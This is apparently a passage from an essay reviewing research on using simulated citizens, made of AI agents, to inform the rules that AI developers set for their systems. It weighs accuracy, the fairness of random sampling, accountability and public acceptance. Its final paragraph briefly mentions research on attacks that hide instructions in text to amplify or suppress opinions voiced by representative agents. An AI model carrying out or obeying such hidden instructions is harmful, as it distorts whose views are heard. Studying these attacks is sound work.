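Simulated discussion is so far a poor substitute for real discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, groups of six AI agents debated Korean policy questions for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position. But in five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when the agents couldn't see one another's contributions. The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on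 two nuclear reactors. These agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. A better model might predict both, but the public would still not have heard the arguments.

Simulation works best for raising new issues. The Korean agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during the debates, and the researchers recommend using such debates to find arguments rather than to represent a public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents and proposed protections modelled on those for human whistleblowers. A developer can judge such a proposal on its merits, so it matters little that no member of the public suggested it. The developer would still need to ask real people to find out how many of them care about it.

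The last advantage is accountability, because participants can compare the final rule with what they asked for and complain publicly if the two don't match. OpenAI made this harder by not checking its final proposals with participants. People who were never surveyed can also complain about a rule, so accountability seems to depend more on what the developer publishes and promises than on whom it asks. But real respondents provide one safeguard, because the developer can't cheaply replace them when it dislikes their answers.

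### The fairness of a random draw

If a developer draws 1,000 people at random from a country of 10 million adults, each adult has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being invited. The people who aren't chosen had the same chance as those who are, and enthusiasts can't improve their odds. A volunteer sample doesn't give everyone an equal chance, because someone who has never heard of the recruiting website has no chance of joining. In *The Case for Using Generative AI*, Rountree and Gastil call randomly selected groups of citizens, with time and resources to study an issue together, the recent "gold standard" for democratic deliberation.

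Nonresponse weakens the claim to fairness. People with two jobs or no internet access may be less able to accept an invitation, so inviting everyone with equal probability doesn't give them an equal chance of being heard. Oversampling a minority deliberately makes the chances of selection unequal. Weighting corrects the national figure for this, but the procedure is then fair because the chances are known rather than because they are equal.

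Equal chances of being asked are not enough to make a procedure fair, because a simulation gives everyone the same zero chance. The people selected must also have real influence on the decision, and a survey that the developer is free to ignore gives them only a little.

### When accuracy may be enough

Most of these objections matter less if the developer only wants good defaults and doesn't claim that anyone consented to them. An assistant has to behave in some way when the user hasn't given instructions, and users benefit from a default that suits them no matter how the developer found it.

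Suppose 45% of people support a proposed default. A random sample of 100 people would wrongly show majority support about 16% of the time. If a simulation has a typical error of 2 points and its errors follow a bell curve, it would make that mistake less than 1% of the time. A developer that insisted on the sample because it contained real people would more often give users a default that most of them oppose.

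A simulation might also cover people whom no panel reaches. *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) makes this case for populations too small to measure reliably, and adds that a researcher can immediately ask simulated people to explain their answers. OpenAI's study left out people who can't read English, and an accurate prediction of their views would be better than no estimate. But models may well be least accurate for the groups that are hardest to reach.

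The argument is strongest for behaviour that users can change. Someone who dislikes a default tone can ask for another, so the developer hardly needs their consent in advance. Rules that override users' instructions are harder to justify this way. Yet OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks in its hierarchy of instructions, the less likely public input is to change it, so the public has the least influence over the rules for which its consent matters most.

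Even for defaults, a simulation needs to do more than match a survey, because it may match people's answers and still fail to predict what they do. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), from a research programme run jointly with the simulation company Artificial Societies, points out that people give up nothing by answering a survey, unlike when they accept a job or buy a heat pump. Real respondents can also mispredict their own behaviour. Someone who says they want a chatbot with opinions may stop using it after a week of hearing its opinions.

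There is also a long-term risk that simulated opinion will shape the real opinion it is meant to predict. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public. A widely used assistant could do this directly. If its developer based its political behaviour on simulated opinion, and users' views then moved towards the assistant's, later surveys would seem to confirm the simulation. A rule based on a real survey could also influence opinion, but it would at least have started from what people had said.

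### What developers and researchers would allow

OpenAI's 2025 study involved real participants, but in one version a reasoning model both proposed the changes to the Model Spec and tested them. OpenAI warns that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people may find those parts hard to interpret. Replacing the participants with a model would also automate the one stage that OpenAI had left to the public.

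Beltoft and colleagues want citizens to have more power than OpenAI gave its participants. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation. At the bottom, consultation is staged to legitimise a decision already made; in the middle, people are asked for their views but nobody has to act on them; at the top, people share power or have it delegated to them. Most collective-alignment surveys belong in the middle, as does the open public input in Beltoft and colleagues' own proposal. They therefore add a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens that has authority over the text.

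The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version and give it equal standing with the main one. If 60% of people opposed an assistant that gives its own political views and 40% wanted one, the document could record both positions, but only if the disagreement persisted after informed discussion and belonged to an identifiable group. A percentage can't establish either condition, whether it comes from real or simulated respondents.

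Beltoft and colleagues tested the proposal with a computer model of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. When developers held half the seats, the process usually kept harmful provisions below 10% of the document until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats almost eliminated the failures but left citizens with less power. However, every developer in the model acts in good faith, and public oversight exists partly because real developers may not. The researchers also admit that they can't fully prevent "participation washing", in which a developer invites the public's views and then ignores them.

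*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on political parties, gives the most detailed guidance on when simulated evidence is acceptable. It starts from the purpose of the focus group. A party that wants to learn how people form and negotiate their views in conversation needs real people, however low the stakes. If the party wants to compare messages, whether simulation is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulation is tied to real data.

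For private brainstorming, they accept even a model prompted to play a voter. For decisions with limited and reversible effects, they call for a simulation built on real data, preferably checked by people. For high-stakes decisions, the party can use a simulation to suggest what to test, but it needs evidence from real groups or experiments before it acts. Under these standards, an AI developer could use simulated respondents to narrow 20 wordings of a rule to three, but would have to ask some of its users before adopting one of the three for hundreds of millions of them.

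Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", where party factions keep commissioning simulations until one supports their position, and of staff losing the skill to interpret real conversations. A developer that simulated the public for several years might also find it had lost that skill when it next needed to ask people something difficult.

### Whether the public would accept it

No published study appears to have asked people whether they would accept an AI developer basing a rule for its system on simulated opinion. The closest evidence is about other uses of AI in collective decisions.

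In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), people judged EU budget decisions made by politicians, by an algorithm or by both together. They rated the algorithm's decisions lowest on input legitimacy, or citizens' influence on a decision. Joint decisions also rated below those made by politicians alone, but by about half as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found an "AI penalty" when AI helps to run public discussions, in an experiment with a representative German sample. Neither study involved simulated citizens, and using them would probably seem more drastic than using an AI moderator.

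People may be more accepting when they can also hear from those affected. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), participants saw predicted levels of support for policies alongside personal experiences that real people had described to an AI interviewer. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their own preferences, but those who explored the display considered the process more legitimate. The study tested predictions and experiences together, so the experiences alone may explain this result.

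Anthis and colleagues ran the closest test, which compared three ways for people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The 746 participants, Americans recruited through Prolific, joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, had an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

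The researchers report that representative agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. Their other two satisfaction measures give lower figures, about 58% and 40%. On perceived fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for AI that speaks for someone it has interviewed. They don't show that people would accept a simulated public, because every participant gave their own views in all three processes. The study also didn't compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, because the other members of each group were simulated. Participants split evenly when asked about that comparison. People who used AI more were also more satisfied with every process, so a Prolific sample may be unusually favourable.

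Representation by agents also raises a fairness problem. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages or cooperated less, and that influence also depended on the underlying model. Two people with identical views could therefore have unequal influence because their agents ran on different models. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies deliberate attacks that hide instructions in text to amplify some opinions or suppress others. In Anthis and colleagues' study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.
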